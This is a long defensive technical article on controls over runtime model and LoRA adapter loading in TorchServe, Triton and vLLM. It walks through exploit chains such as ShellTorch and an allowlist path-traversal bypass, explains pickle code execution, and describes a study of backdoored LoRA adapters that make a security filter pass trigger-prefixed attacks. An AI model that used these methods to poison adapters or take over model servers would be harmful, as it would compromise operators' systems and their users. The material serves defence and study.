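# Controls on runtime model and adapter loading in AI model servers

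## What do controls on runtime model loading restrict?

A model server is software that keeps trained machine-learning models in memory, runs them on inputs that other programs send over a network, such as a photograph or a question, and returns the results. Well-known open-source examples are TorchServe, from the PyTorch project; Triton, from NVIDIA; and vLLM, which specialises in large language models. KServe starts and manages model servers on Kubernetes, a system for running software containers across many machines. TorchServe remains available, but its maintainers plan no further fixes or security patches, according to PyTorch's *Security Policy*.

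A server loads models from its model repository, a directory or storage bucket that TorchServe calls the "model store". NVIDIA's *Model Repository* describes the layout for Triton, in which each model has its own directory with a configuration file and a numbered subdirectory for each version. The repository can be on a local disk or in Google, Amazon or Microsoft cloud storage.

Programs send requests to a server through endpoints, network addresses each with one function. Some endpoints return predictions, and those that load, unload or configure models make up the management API. TorchServe keeps the two groups on separate network ports, according to PyTorch's *Management API*, while vLLM serves both from the same port.

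Runtime loading means adding or replacing a model on a server without restarting it. This is dangerous because a person who can load a model can often run their own programs on that machine. Controls on runtime loading restrict who can load models and which files they can use.

### Why operators load models at runtime

A server that reads its model repository only at startup is by far the easiest kind to secure. Operators load models at runtime partly to save money, because graphics processors (GPUs) are expensive and a model that receives three requests a day does not justify its own. AWS therefore lets SageMaker customers put many Triton models on one instance. By default, the instance starts with no model in memory, and each prediction request specifies the model archive it needs.

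Another reason to load models at runtime is to update them. NVIDIA's *Model Management* describes a Triton mode in which the server detects that a model has changed and loads the new version without loss of availability.

Language models have added the LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). Ordinary fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights, often many gigabytes. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that the server applies to an unchanged base model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, sets out the arithmetic. Take one weight matrix W of the base model, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer computes

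h = Wx + BAx

With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, and the two adapter matrices together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A rank of 16 is the median in Kliukovkin's census of 7,051 public adapters.

A server can add BA into W permanently. Each answer then takes no more computation than the base model's, but that full copy of W serves only one adapter. If the server instead leaves W unchanged and computes BAx separately, requests for different adapters can share one copy of the base model and even one batch. This makes it practical to give every customer or task its own variant, and Kliukovkin describes operators with hundreds to millions of them. In research prototypes, the median main experiment used only 20 adapters. Demand is also very uneven, with 1% of the adapters in the census receiving 30% of the downloads. Keeping every adapter in memory would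 waste space, and restarting the server for each new customer would interrupt all the others, so operators load adapters as they need them.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to allow runtime loading. A training program updates an adapter, the server generates text with it, and the program uses the result to update the adapter again. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* documents an option for this loop that replaces an adapter under the same name while other requests continue. The developers still advise against any runtime adapter loading in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted.

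### Why loading a model can run code

Model files store very large tables of numbers, and many also contain programs or use a format that the loading software executes.

TorchServe loads models from `.mar` archives, which can contain a handler as well as weights. The handler is Python code that prepares the input, calls the model and formats the output. TorchServe executes any Python in the archive, and PyTorch warns that running the server in a container does not guarantee isolation. The code can also read all of the server's environment variables, which may include cloud credentials. PyTorch's *Advanced configuration* describes a filter that operators can set to hide these variables, but by default it hides none of them.

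Triton runs each model through a backend, a component that handles a particular model format. For the Python backend, the model is a Python script, and a complete repository entry can consist of a configuration file and one `model.py`. A single script in a separate backend directory can also serve many models, as NVIDIA's *Python-based Backends* illustrates with Triton's own vLLM backend. Write access to that directory therefore matters as much as write access to the repository. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* says that Triton provides no sandbox, so such code can use the files, credentials and network access of the process in which it runs.

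Pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects, can run code without a separate script. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine, which rebuilds the saved object step by step. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that these instructions can import and call Python functions, so a malicious file can run commands while the server reads what should be weights. Newer formats such as safetensors restrict a file to a fixed data layout with nothing to execute. Pickle is still in use, however. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). Restricted loaders, which permit only a list of approved functions, reduce the danger but also reject some harmless files. One of them, PickleBall, failed to load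 51 of 252 benign models in its own evaluation, a failure rate that could tempt operators to turn the restriction off.

Some Hugging Face repositories ship Python files alongside the weights, because a new architecture may need layers that the standard software does not have. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted 36,697 such repositories out of 2.1 million, or 1.74%. Of these custom models, 64.4% are for text generation, which is what vLLM does. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run these files only if the caller sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw that let a model's configuration file run code with the option off. The vulnerability coordinators at CERT/CC described another flaw that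 saved remote code to disk before checking for consent, though without running it.

A LoRA adapter in safetensors format avoids all of these problems because it contains matrices and no code, but it still changes what the model does. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turned a small language model into a security filter, which labelled each incoming prompt as benign or as an attempted attack. He added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. In each poisoned example, an attack prompt began with a particular citation and was labelled "benign". The resulting adapter scored 95.7% on the ordinary test set, the same as an adapter trained without the poisoned examples, but the filter labelled every attack that began with the citation as benign.

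A scanner that looks for code would find nothing in such a file, and the usual accuracy tests would not help either, as *LoRA-Patch* (2026) also stresses. Better detectors exist but are fragile. Lelle found a statistic of the weights that perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on the small model, but its score fell to 0.65 on a larger model from the same family, where 0.5 is chance. Testing adapters with probe phrases carried over better between models, although it worked best when the phrases resembled the trigger, which a defender would not know. It therefore seems safer to rely on controlling who loads adapters and where they come from than on inspecting the file.

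### The path of a load request

A deployment script can add a model to a running TorchServe server by sending the management API a request with the address of an archive and, optionally, a handler and the number of worker processes to start. Controls can act at four points between that request and the model being loaded into memory.

A server may have no endpoint for loading models or adapters, or may reject every request to it. When TorchServe's switch for registering and deleting models is off, the caller gets error 405, "method not allowed", as PyTorch's *Model API Control* shows. In one of Triton's modes, every load request returns an error. vLLM creates its adapter endpoints only if the operator has set both a startup flag and an environment variable, according to vLLM's *Security*.

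Controls also restrict who may call the endpoint when it is enabled. TorchServe accepts connections only from its own machine unless the operator changes the address, and it requires a management token, although an evidently older passage in its configuration guide still describes it as having no native authentication. Triton can require a shared secret for chosen groups of endpoints, and vLLM can require an API key. With vLLM's resolver plugins, however, callers who aren't administrators can also trigger loading, because an ordinary prediction request that names an unfamiliar adapter makes the server look for that adapter and load it.

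The server has to fetch the model's files, and a control can limit where they come from. TorchServe checks the address against an allowlist of permitted sources and refuses any others. A local archive must also be directly in the model store. KServe instead uses a separate container, the storage initializer, to download the model before the model server starts.

The last control restricts who can write to the model repository. When the server loads a model, it reads the archive and starts worker processes, which run the model's code and load its weights into memory. (TorchServe starts no workers for a newly registered model unless the request asks for them.) Even if a model passed the earlier checks, its files are only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can change them. An intruder who can overwrite an approved archive doesn't need to send a load request, because the server will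 load the altered files at the next legitimate load or restart. In Triton's `poll` mode, the server checks the repository at intervals and loads what has changed, so saving a file has the same effect as a load request.

`trust_remote_code` and restricted pickle loaders act during the load itself, not at any of these places. They limit what the files can do once the server has them.

| Control | Where it acts | Current default |
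|---|---|---|
| TorchServe model API switch (`enable_model_api`) | Endpoint | Off |
| TorchServe token authorization | Caller | On |
| TorchServe listening address | Caller | Same machine only |
| TorchServe URL allowlist (`allowed_urls`) | Source of files | Permits all web addresses and local files |
| Triton model control mode | Endpoint | `none`: no changes after startup |
| Triton restricted-API options | Caller | Unset; no secret required |
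| vLLM runtime LoRA switch (`VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, with `--enable-lora`) | Endpoint | Both off |
| vLLM API key | Caller | Unset; no key required |
| `trust_remote_code` in Transformers and vLLM | During the load | Off |
| Read-only model repository | Write access | Left to the operator; NVIDIA's example launch command for Triton sets no read-only flag |
| KServe storage initializer | Source of files | Runs when a service's specification gives a storage address |

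TorchServe, Triton and vLLM all refuse runtime loading by default. Enabling it leaves much less protection. TorchServe still requires a token and listens only locally, but its allowlist excludes nothing. Triton and vLLM accept load requests from anyone who can reach them until the operator adds a credential or a network barrier.

### Four kinds of failure

A control can fail in four ways, each with an invented example here:

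- An open default is a control that exists but permits everything until the operator sets it. A server ships with an allowlist that matches every address, and nobody edits it.
- A bypass is a flaw that defeats a control the operator has set correctly. The allowlist names one trusted site, but the server follows a redirect from that site to a stranger's.
- A misconfiguration occurs when an operator, a guide or a platform sets a control to a weaker value than the deployment needs. A tutorial turns on runtime loading for a demonstration, and a team copies the line into production.
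- An uncovered route is another way to the same result, one that the control was never built to block. The load endpoint is off, but a contractor with access to the storage bucket replaces the model file the night before a restart.

A failure is an open default if the operator never touched a permissive setting, and a misconfiguration if somebody chose the permissive value. Whether a failure is a bypass or an uncovered route depends on what the developers meant the control to do. For example, vLLM's API key protects the adapter endpoints but not `/update_weights`, which can change the weights of the model itself. This endpoint is an uncovered route because vLLM openly lists it among those that need no key. A patch can close a bypass, but an uncovered route stays open until the operator blocks it by some other means.

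## How did TorchServe's URL allowlist work, and how did it fail?

TorchServe's allowlist is a setting named `allowed_urls`, which holds one or more comma-separated regular expressions (patterns that match text). When a caller asks to register a model from a URL, TorchServe fetches the archive only if the URL matches one of these patterns. The list also applies to workflow archives, which are `.war` files that chain several models together.

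Until the operator sets the list, it holds a single pattern:

`file://.*|http(s)?://.*`

In a regular expression, a dot matches any one character and an asterisk allows any number of repetitions, so `.*` matches anything. The vertical bar means "or", and the question mark makes the `s` optional. The default therefore allows every file address and every HTTP or HTTPS address.

A caller can also register an archive by its bare file name. TorchServe then looks for the file in the model store without checking the allowlist. A `file://` address, by contrast, can point to any folder on the machine. TorchServe copies the archive from that folder into the model store, where it also saves archives from the web. Every successful fetch therefore leaves a file in the one place the allowlist does not cover.

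PyTorch documents `allowed_urls` under "Other properties", a group it describes as mostly for performance tuning. The entry comes between a limit on image size and the path of the workflow folder. Encryption and the environment variable filter each have their own heading, so an operator who skims the manual for security settings could easily miss the allowlist.

Operators usually set the list in the configuration file, `config.properties`. An environment variable can set it only if that file also contains `use_env_allowed_urls=true`. PyTorch cites security as the reason without elaborating. Environment variables override the file in TorchServe, so the extra setting is probably meant to stop anyone who can edit a container's environment from replacing the list. The protection is only partial, because another environment variable, `TS_CONFIG_FILE`, determines which configuration file the server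 reads. Someone who controls the environment could point it to a file with a looser list.

An operator can also lose the list by accident. If nobody specifies a configuration file, TorchServe looks for one in the folder it was launched from, and if there is none, it uses built-in defaults. If a team writes a careful list but then starts the server from a folder without a configuration file, TorchServe uses the default pattern, which allows everything.

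### ShellTorch

In July 2023 researchers at Oligo Security reported ShellTorch, a chain of flaws that let a stranger take over a TorchServe server. Its central flaw is CVE-2023-43654 (a CVE number is the public identifier of a software vulnerability). In *Shelltorch Explained*, Katz, Lumelsky and Kaplan (2024) say they followed the official installation guide and kept the default configuration, and nothing blocked them at any step.

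The attacker first had to reach the management API. According to the manual, it accepted connections only from the server's own machine, at 127.0.0.1. But the `config.properties` file that the developers shipped bound it to 0.0.0.0, which means every network interface on the machine. The Docker startup script printed a hard-coded 127.0.0.1 whatever the real setting was. The management API required no credentials at the time, so anyone who could reach port 8081 could use it.

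The attacker then sent a registration request with the address of their own web server. The default list accepted it because TorchServe checked only that the address was a valid file path or web address. Making a server fetch an address the attacker chooses is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). SSRF is often dangerous because the server can reach internal systems that the attacker can't, but the greater danger here was that TorchServe saved the reply in its model store as something to load.

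Finally, TorchServe ran the code in the archive, so the attacker only had to put commands in its Python handler. Katz and colleagues also found a second way to run code, through the settings file in a workflow archive. TorchServe read this file, written in the configuration format YAML, with the Java library SnakeYAML. The developers had used the library in a mode that lets a file create Java objects of any type, so a crafted file could make the server download and run a Java program. This flaw is tracked separately as CVE-2022-1471.

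The allowlist mattered only in the middle step of the attack, and it failed because by default it accepted any URL. A list that named only the operator's own storage would have blocked an attacker's archive even with the management port open to the internet. The project itself had exposed that port by shipping a misconfigured file that contradicted its own manual.

Oligo also reported a flaw that an allowlist would have done little to prevent. TorchServe unpacked archives without checking that each file stayed inside the intended directory, so a crafted archive could overwrite Python files elsewhere on the machine. This kind of path traversal, which uses archives, is called ZipSlip. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1972*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, notes that the flaw could help an attacker hide harmful code in a public model. Version 0.9.0 fixed it by checking the paths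 before extraction.

An allowlist entry for a public model hub admits anything its users upload, so it gives little protection unless it names a particular account or repository. Katz and colleagues uploaded a model with a malicious YAML file to Hugging Face and saw that the platform did not scan the file. They stopped there to avoid infecting anyone.

Oligo's scan found thousands of servers exposed to the internet. The Record's *AWS warns of ‘ShellTorch’ issue affecting code related to AI models*, a news report from October 2023, noted that neither AWS nor Oligo had described any real attacks. However, attackers did not have to work out the details themselves, because the security company Rapid7 added a working exploit to Metasploit, its widely used penetration testing toolkit. The exploit combined the open allowlist with the SnakeYAML flaw.

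Katz and colleagues give most of the dates in this timeline:

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Oligo reports the flaws to AWS and Meta, which maintain TorchServe |
| 1 August | AWS replies |
| 7 August | Oligo sends its full report |
| 8 August | The developers fix the SnakeYAML flaw in the development version |
| 12 August | TorchServe's maintainers acknowledge the issue |
| 28 August | The maintainers release version 0.8.2, with a warning about the default configuration |
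| 12 September | Amazon updates its ready-made container images |
| 28 September | The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes its entry for CVE-2023-43654 |
| 2 October | Meta changes the default management address; AWS publishes an advisory |
| 3 October | Google publishes an advisory; Oligo announces its findings |

### Did version 0.8.2 fix the problem?

Version 0.8.2 warns operators who are using the default list but does not change the default. NVD's *CVE-2023-43654 Detail* describes the warning and leaves operators responsible for configuring `allowed_urls`.

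The companies involved disagreed about whether this release fixed the flaw. AWS's *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023) told customers that 0.8.2 "resolves these issues". A Meta spokesperson went further in SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies*, saying that the August patches had made Oligo's exploit chain "moot". Oligo Security had written in its disclosure that the update "only adds a warning" and does not fix the request forgery. Nine months later, Katz and colleagues still held that the flaw remained on any server whose operator had not replaced the default list.

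Oligo was right about the allowlist itself. TorchServe's security policy, which lists 0.11.1 as the supported version, still states that TorchServe registers models from all URLs by default, and PyTorch advises operators to set the allowlist themselves.

Meta's statement, however, was about the attack chain, which fails if any one step is blocked. The SnakeYAML fix closed the route through the YAML file, but the route through the Python handler required only a management API that the attacker could reach and a list that admitted the attacker's address. According to Oligo's timeline, Meta changed the management address on 2 October, five weeks after the release of 0.8.2. If that date is right, a new installation of 0.8.2 with the shipped configuration was still open to the simpler attack throughout September. "Moot" fairly described the remote attack on new installations only from October,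 and even then it did not apply to operators who had kept their old configuration file or opened the port on purpose.

Maintainers and critics disagreed about who should set the list. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-553* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which presents loading from any URL as an ability that users are responsible for configuring. The maintainers couldn't know where each operator kept models, and a stricter default would have broken every deployment that fetched archives from the web. But most people never change a default, least of all one listed under performance tuning. Callie Guenther of the security company Critical Start told The Record that an allowlist that accepts every domain is itself a loophole. The maintainers' argument about breakage also looks weaker in hindsight, because less than a year later they turned off runtime registration altogether, which broke the same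 deployments and more.

TorchServe's developers and Oligo also disagreed about the flaw's severity. The developers rated it "high", while Oligo called it critical, in line with the OSV entry's score of 9.8 out of 10.

Because the advisory gives 0.8.2 as the fixed version, OSV lists only earlier versions as affected. A security scanner that compares version numbers will therefore not flag a server running 0.8.2 or later for this vulnerability, even if the server's allowlist still admits any internet address.

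### How a file that TorchServe refused could still load

Operators who followed Oligo's advice and set an allowlist were still not fully protected. Researchers at Kroll, a risk consultancy, found a way to bypass it, which became CVE-2024-35198 in July 2024.

Kroll (2024) used an allowlist that permitted one Amazon storage bucket and the local folder `/tmp`. The attack took two requests. The first requested an archive at a path that began with `/tmp/` but then used "..", the notation for moving up one folder, to reach a folder that was not on the list. TorchServe returned an error that relative paths are not allowed, but it had already copied the archive into the model store. The second request gave only the archive's file name, and TorchServe loaded it because the list does not apply to bare file names.

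The allowlist compared the path as plain text. A path containing ".." passed because it began with the permitted folder and the rest matched `.*`, which accepts dots and slashes like any other characters. A separate check for ".." did detect the problem, but too late.

The code change confirms this order. According to Miggo's *CVE-2024-35198*, an analysis by a security firm, the function that handled model downloads called the download routine before checking the address for "..". The developers fixed this by moving the existing check above the download, and they added tests to confirm that a refused file does not remain in the model store. NVD's *CVE-2024-35198 Detail* gives the same account and lists 0.11.0 as the first fixed version.

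This was a true bypass of the allowlist. OSV's *CVE-2024-35198* (2024) scores it 9.8, the same as ShellTorch, which seems high for what Kroll demonstrated, because the attacker needed both access to the management API and a malicious archive somewhere on the server's disk, for example in a folder where another application stores uploads. NVD's description covers any URL that contains "..", so it may also apply to web addresses. Kroll's example used only local files, and with a web address the result would depend on how the download code and the remote server interpret the dots. NVD lists no workaround, but an allowlist without any `file://` entry should have stopped the attack Kroll demonstrated, because the path would have failed the first check.

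The management API was easier to reach than the manual suggested. AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024) announced the bypass together with a second flaw, CVE-2024-35199. TorchServe offers the same functions over HTTP and gRPC, a protocol that programs use for fast calls to one another. When started outside a Docker container, versions 0.3.0 to 0.10.0 opened both gRPC ports on every network interface, including the port for the management API.

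This nearly repeated the ShellTorch mistake on a different port, with the same wrong assurance in the manual. In 2023, Oligo had advised setting `management_address` to the local machine, which closes port 8081 but does not affect gRPC. An operator who had followed all of Oligo's advice, including using an allowlist, could still have had an exposed management API and an allowlist that an attacker could bypass. Version 0.11.0 fixed both flaws.

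Files already in the model store remained exempt from the allowlist after the fix. An operator who tightens a loose list should check what the store contains, because anyone with access to the management API can register by name an archive that was saved while the list was loose.

### How much does the manual's example admit?

PyTorch's manual illustrates the setting with a list of two patterns, one for Amazon's S3 storage service and one for the TorchServe project's own site:

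`allowed_urls=https://s3.amazonaws.com/.*,https://torchserve.pytorch.org/.*`

The S3 pattern is much too broad for production because it ends right after the host name. In this form of address, the bucket name comes next, as the first part of the path, so the pattern admits every bucket reachable at that host. Anybody with an Amazon account can create a bucket and make its files public, so an attacker can host a malicious archive at a URL that the pattern allows.

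Oligo Security recommended exactly these two patterns as a defence against ShellTorch, with a note to replace the addresses as applicable. An operator who really does keep models in S3 could reasonably conclude that the first one needs no replacement. Kroll's example is better because it includes the bucket:

`https://s3.amazonaws.com/targetbucket/.*`

A smaller gap remains because the dots in the host name are unescaped. Each dot matches any character, so the pattern also accepts a host named `s3-amazonaws.com`, and whoever controls such a lookalike domain can serve archives from it. A backslash normally makes a dot literal, but `config.properties` uses Java's properties format, which silently drops a single backslash before a dot. The operator has to write two backslashes or use `[.]`, which also matches only a literal dot.

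The table compares the three versions, assuming that a pattern must match the whole address, as the `.*` at the end of PyTorch's examples suggests.

| Source of the archive | `https://s3.amazonaws.com/.*` | `https://s3.amazonaws.com/targetbucket/.*` | `https://s3[.]amazonaws[.]com/targetbucket/.*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's bucket, `targetbucket` | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| A stranger's bucket on the same host | Admits | Refuses | Refuses |
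| A folder named `targetbucket` on the lookalike host `s3-amazonaws.com` | Admits | Admits | Refuses |
| A host whose name merely begins with `s3.amazonaws.com` and then continues | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The last row depends on the slash after `com`. Without it, an attacker could append their own domain to Amazon's and the URL would still match. PyTorch's example includes the slash, but it is easy to drop when copying.

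Redirects are harder to judge. The list applies to the address in the registration request. If a permitted web server redirects the download and TorchServe follows, the archive comes from an address that no pattern has matched. PyTorch's manual describes no second check. Java's long-standing HTTP client follows redirects within the same protocol by default, and most of TorchServe's front end is Java, so it is prudent to assume that TorchServe follows them until a test proves otherwise. Neither Oligo nor Kroll reported an attack of this kind. The risk is probably small for a storage bucket that the operator controls, and larger for a general website with many pages that redirect to other sites.

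### The same kind of mistake in vLLM

vLLM also has an allowlist for addresses, though for a different purpose. Some language models accept images or video, and a user can supply a link in place of the file. vLLM then downloads it, which creates an opening for SSRF, and operators can limit the domains from which it does so. This list has no effect on which models or adapters the server loads.

In early 2026 vLLM's developers fixed an SSRF flaw in these downloads (CVE-2026-24779), but the fix could be bypassed (CVE-2026-25960). According to NixOS's *SSRF Protection Bypass in vLLM*, an entry in a Linux distribution's security tracker, the check used the software library urllib3 to extract the host name from an address, while the download code used aiohttp, which relies on a third library, yarl, to do this. The libraries parse certain unusual addresses differently, so an attacker could write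 an address in which the check found a permitted host and the download code found a different one. The bypass affected versions from 0.15.1 until 0.17.0 fixed it.

The TorchServe bypass resembled this one in that the component that approved an address interpreted it differently from the component that used it. TorchServe's allowlist matched a path as text that began with `/tmp/`, but the operating system resolved it to another folder. A more reliable design interprets the address once, resolves any ".." in it, checks the result, and passes that same result to the download code. The TorchServe fix is cruder and rejects any address that contains "..". This is probably sufficient for model archives, whose addresses have no good reason to contain it.

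### Registration off by default

The maintainers released version 0.11.1 on 18 July 2024, the same day they and AWS disclosed the bypass. According to PyTorch's release notes, this version left the allowlist unchanged but added two controls in front of it, both on by default and covering HTTP and gRPC.

The first is the model API switch, `enable_model_api`, which now defaults to `false`. With that setting, TorchServe loads the models that the operator names at startup, then rejects any request to register or delete a model with error 405, without checking the allowlist. A caller with the right credentials can still use the rest of the management API, for example to change the number of workers for a model or to make a different registered version the default.

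The second control requires callers to present a token. According to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*, the server creates three keys at startup and writes them to `key_file.json` in its working directory. Prediction requests need the inference key, and management requests need the management key. Both expire after 60 minutes unless the operator sets another period. The third key is for requesting replacements. An operator can give ordinary users the inference key and keep the management key for those who add and remove models.

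The file needs as much protection as the keys. In PyTorch's example, the key for requesting replacements has no expiry time, so someone who reads the file once could apparently keep getting new management keys until the server shuts down and deletes the file. A malicious model might also be able to read the file, since its code runs on the same machine, so tokens are a poor defence against a model that is already running, although they do keep outsiders away from the management API.

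Sources disagree about whether 0.11.1 also changed the allowlist. Kroll's article states that the new version has a default value for `allowed_urls` that prevents remote loading until the operator configures it. PyTorch's manual and its security policy for 0.11.1 both state that the default allows all URLs, and the release notes mention only the switch and the tokens. PyTorch's documents are the better evidence, and Kroll may have attributed the effect of the switch to the list. The difference doesn't matter on a server with default settings, because TorchServe refuses remote models either way. But an operator who turns registration back on and relies on Kroll's description would expect the list to block unknown addresses, when by PyTorch's account it allows them.

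### Which setting wins?

An operator can set these controls in up to three places, and the settings may conflict. In TorchServe, an environment variable overrides the command line, which overrides the configuration file.

| Control | Configuration file | Command line | Environment variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL allowlist | `allowed_urls` | No option in the manual | Works only if the file contains `use_env_allowed_urls=true` |
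| Model API switch | `enable_model_api` | `--enable-model-api`, which can only turn registration on | `TS_ENABLE_MODEL_API`, if the file contains `enable_envvars_config=true` |
| Token authorization | `disable_token_authorization` | `--disable-token-auth`, which can only turn tokens off | `TS_DISABLE_TOKEN_AUTHORIZATION`, under the same condition |

Both command-line options can only weaken the server's security. For the model API switch, PyTorch explains that starting the server with `--enable-model-api` turns registration on even if the configuration file contains `enable_model_api=false`, and that no command-line option can turn it off if the file contains `true`. The token setting behaves the same way, so one extra option in a launch script can override a secure setting in the configuration file.

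A security team that reviews only `config.properties` can therefore misjudge a server, because the launch script, which may belong to another team, can turn off both controls even when the file looks strict. According to the documented order of priority, setting `enable_envvars_config=true` in the file and `TS_ENABLE_MODEL_API=false` in the environment should stop the command-line option from taking effect. But this also lets whoever controls the environment change many other settings. The gain may also be slight in container deployments, where the environment and the launch command usually come from the same deployment file. Reviewing that file along with `config.properties` is simpler.

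### The end of maintenance

The allowlist's default is unlikely to change in a future release because the project is no longer actively maintained, according to a notice at the top of PyTorch's security policy. The table of supported versions just below the notice still has a tick beside 0.11.1, which could mislead readers who skip the notice.

Operators who stay with TorchServe need at least version 0.11.1, because it turns registration off by default and includes the fixes for ShellTorch's YAML flaw, ZipSlip, the exposed gRPC ports and the ".." bypass. If somebody finds another way around the allowlist, such as a redirect, operators will have to patch the code themselves or block the route outside the server. They will have to do the same for new flaws in the libraries TorchServe uses, like the SnakeYAML flaw that affected it in 2023.

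## What does each Triton model control mode allow?

Triton's startup option `--model-control-mode` can be set to `none`, `poll` or `explicit`, and the default is `none`. With that default, Triton's developers had already turned off runtime model loading years before TorchServe's developers turned off runtime registration by default in 2024. The table follows NVIDIA's current manual, except for the bottom right entry, which comes from users' reports.

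| Event | `none` | `poll` | `explicit` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server starts | Loads every model in the repository | Loads every model in the repository | Loads only the models that the operator lists with `--load-model`; without a list, loads nothing |
| A file in the repository changes | No effect until a restart | Triton loads the change at its next check | No effect until a load request or a restart |
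| A caller asks to load or unload a model | Error | Error | Triton carries out the request |
| A caller sends model files with the request | Error | Error | Triton loads them from a temporary folder |

### What `none` leaves open

In `none` mode, Triton reads the repository once, at startup. If a model fails to load, Triton marks it "UNAVAILABLE", and no request can trigger another attempt. NVIDIA recommends this mode for everyone who doesn't need dynamic updates.

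An intruder who has altered files in the repository still has to wait for a restart, but may be able to cause one by crashing the server. Kubernetes normally restarts a container that crashes, and researchers have found several ways to crash Triton over the network. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes one, which relies on HTTP letting a client send a request in many small chunks. For every chunk of about six bytes, Triton reserved 16 bytes of stack, a small area of working memory, so a request cut into thousands of chunks could exhaust it. The flawed code handled ordinary prediction requests as well as load and unload requests, so no control mode could have stopped attackers from reaching it. In 2026 ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, circulated a notice of further flaws that let a malformed request or header crash the server.

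`none` also loads everything it finds. If an intruder adds a directory to the repository, it becomes a live model at the next restart, even though nobody ever approved a model of that name. A server in `explicit` mode with a fixed list of names would ignore the extra directory, but it would also accept load requests. No mode limits startup to a list and refuses load requests as well. An operator who wants both has to run `explicit` and block the load endpoint by other means. (The list has to contain real names, because `--load-model=*` loads the whole repository.)

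Triton loads code from its backend, cache and repository agent directories. Repository agents are plug-ins that act when a model loads. NVIDIA warns that an untrusted file in any of these directories can lead to arbitrary code execution, and the model control mode does not govern any of them.

### How `poll` turns a file into a load request

To turn polling on, the operator selects the mode and sets `--repository-poll-secs`, the number of seconds between checks, to a value above zero. Triton then acts on almost any change it finds. It treats a new directory as a new model and reloads a model when one of its configuration or label files changes. NVIDIA cautions that even the temporary file some text editors create during a configuration edit can trigger a full reload.

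When somebody adds a numbered subdirectory to an existing model, Triton loads it as another version, which may become the default for callers depending on the model's version policy. An intruder can therefore change a model's answers without touching any approved file. A monitoring tool that only compares the approved files with their recorded checksums would not detect this.

If a reload fails, the old model stays in service. This keeps the model available, but an intruder's failed reload causes no outage, so the operator may learn of it only from the server's log.

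In the Triton manual, NVIDIA advises against using `poll` in production for reliability reasons. Triton does not coordinate its checks with file copying, so it may read a partially copied model. NVIDIA warns about code execution through both polling and the load API in its separate secure deployment guide.

In `poll` mode, Triton rejects load requests, so someone who can reach the server's network port cannot use the API to add a model. Control over which models are added then depends on who can write to the repository's storage. If the repository is a cloud bucket, training pipelines, build systems and former colleagues' accounts may all have write access, and these often outnumber the people who can reach the server.

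### When did `none` become the default?

`poll` was the default in version 1.13.0, according to NVIDIA's archived manual. NVIDIA described `explicit` as experimental in that version because some backends would probably have trouble with repeated loading and unloading. By version 2.2.0, NVIDIA had made `none` the default and dropped the warning about `explicit`.

Judging by its version number, Triton 2.2.0 dates from roughly the second half of 2020. Version 2.42.0 shipped in container 24.01, for January 2024, and NVIDIA publishes about one release a month.

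On a server running 1.13.0 with default settings, anyone who could write to the repository could get a model loaded within one polling interval. The same launch command on 2.2.0 started a stricter server that didn't load new models automatically, which may have puzzled teams that relied on automatic updates. The quickest fix was to add `--model-control-mode=poll`, which restored the old exposure by choice rather than by default. Launch scripts from that period are worth checking for this flag.

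### What a load request can carry

In `explicit` mode, the simplest load request names a model, and Triton loads the directory of that name from the repository. An unload request removes a model from memory, so a hostile caller can also use one to take a service down.

According to NVIDIA, the caller can send a new configuration with the load request. The configuration determines, among other things, which backend runs the model and how many copies Triton starts. The settings in use may therefore differ from those in the `config.pbtxt` file on disk, and an auditor who reads only the repository would not notice.

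A load request can also contain the model itself. On GitHub, a user who wanted to protect encrypted models asked whether Triton could accept a model's binary data through the API, without using the file system. One reply said that Triton already supported this and linked to the load request section of NVIDIA's model repository protocol. Another pointed to the matching options in NVIDIA's Python client.

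Two bug reports describe attempts to use this feature. In *Model loaded via model repository api does not appear after querying it*, the user ogvalt sent the configuration and data of one of NVIDIA's example models to a server running version 2.42.0 and reported that the model loaded. In GitHub's *[GRPC_CLIENT] LoadModel with serialized model raise an error*, a user sent a small model to a Windows server in `explicit` mode, and the load failed. The error message showed that Triton had tried to write the model to a folder inside the Windows temporary directory and could not open the file. The configured repository was elsewhere. According to the user, the same code worked on Linux and in Docker.

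So Triton saves the files it receives in a temporary folder and loads the model from there. The user with the encrypted models would therefore not have avoided the disk entirely. Making the repository read-only does not stop such a load, because Triton never has to write to the repository. Callers can therefore load their own models even in `explicit` mode with a read-only repository, though an operator might reasonably expect this setup to limit them to approved models. Among the four kinds of failure, this is an uncovered route, because read-only storage protects only the files in the repository.

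Neither user sent a Python script, but a model for the Python backend is just a script and a configuration. The caller can supply both, so it is prudent to assume that anyone who can send a load request can run code on the server. NVIDIA's warning about the load API supports this assumption. Blocking writes to the server's temporary folder might be a defence, since the Windows error suggests that the load cannot finish without them. Nobody seems to have tested this as a security measure, and other parts of the server may need that folder.

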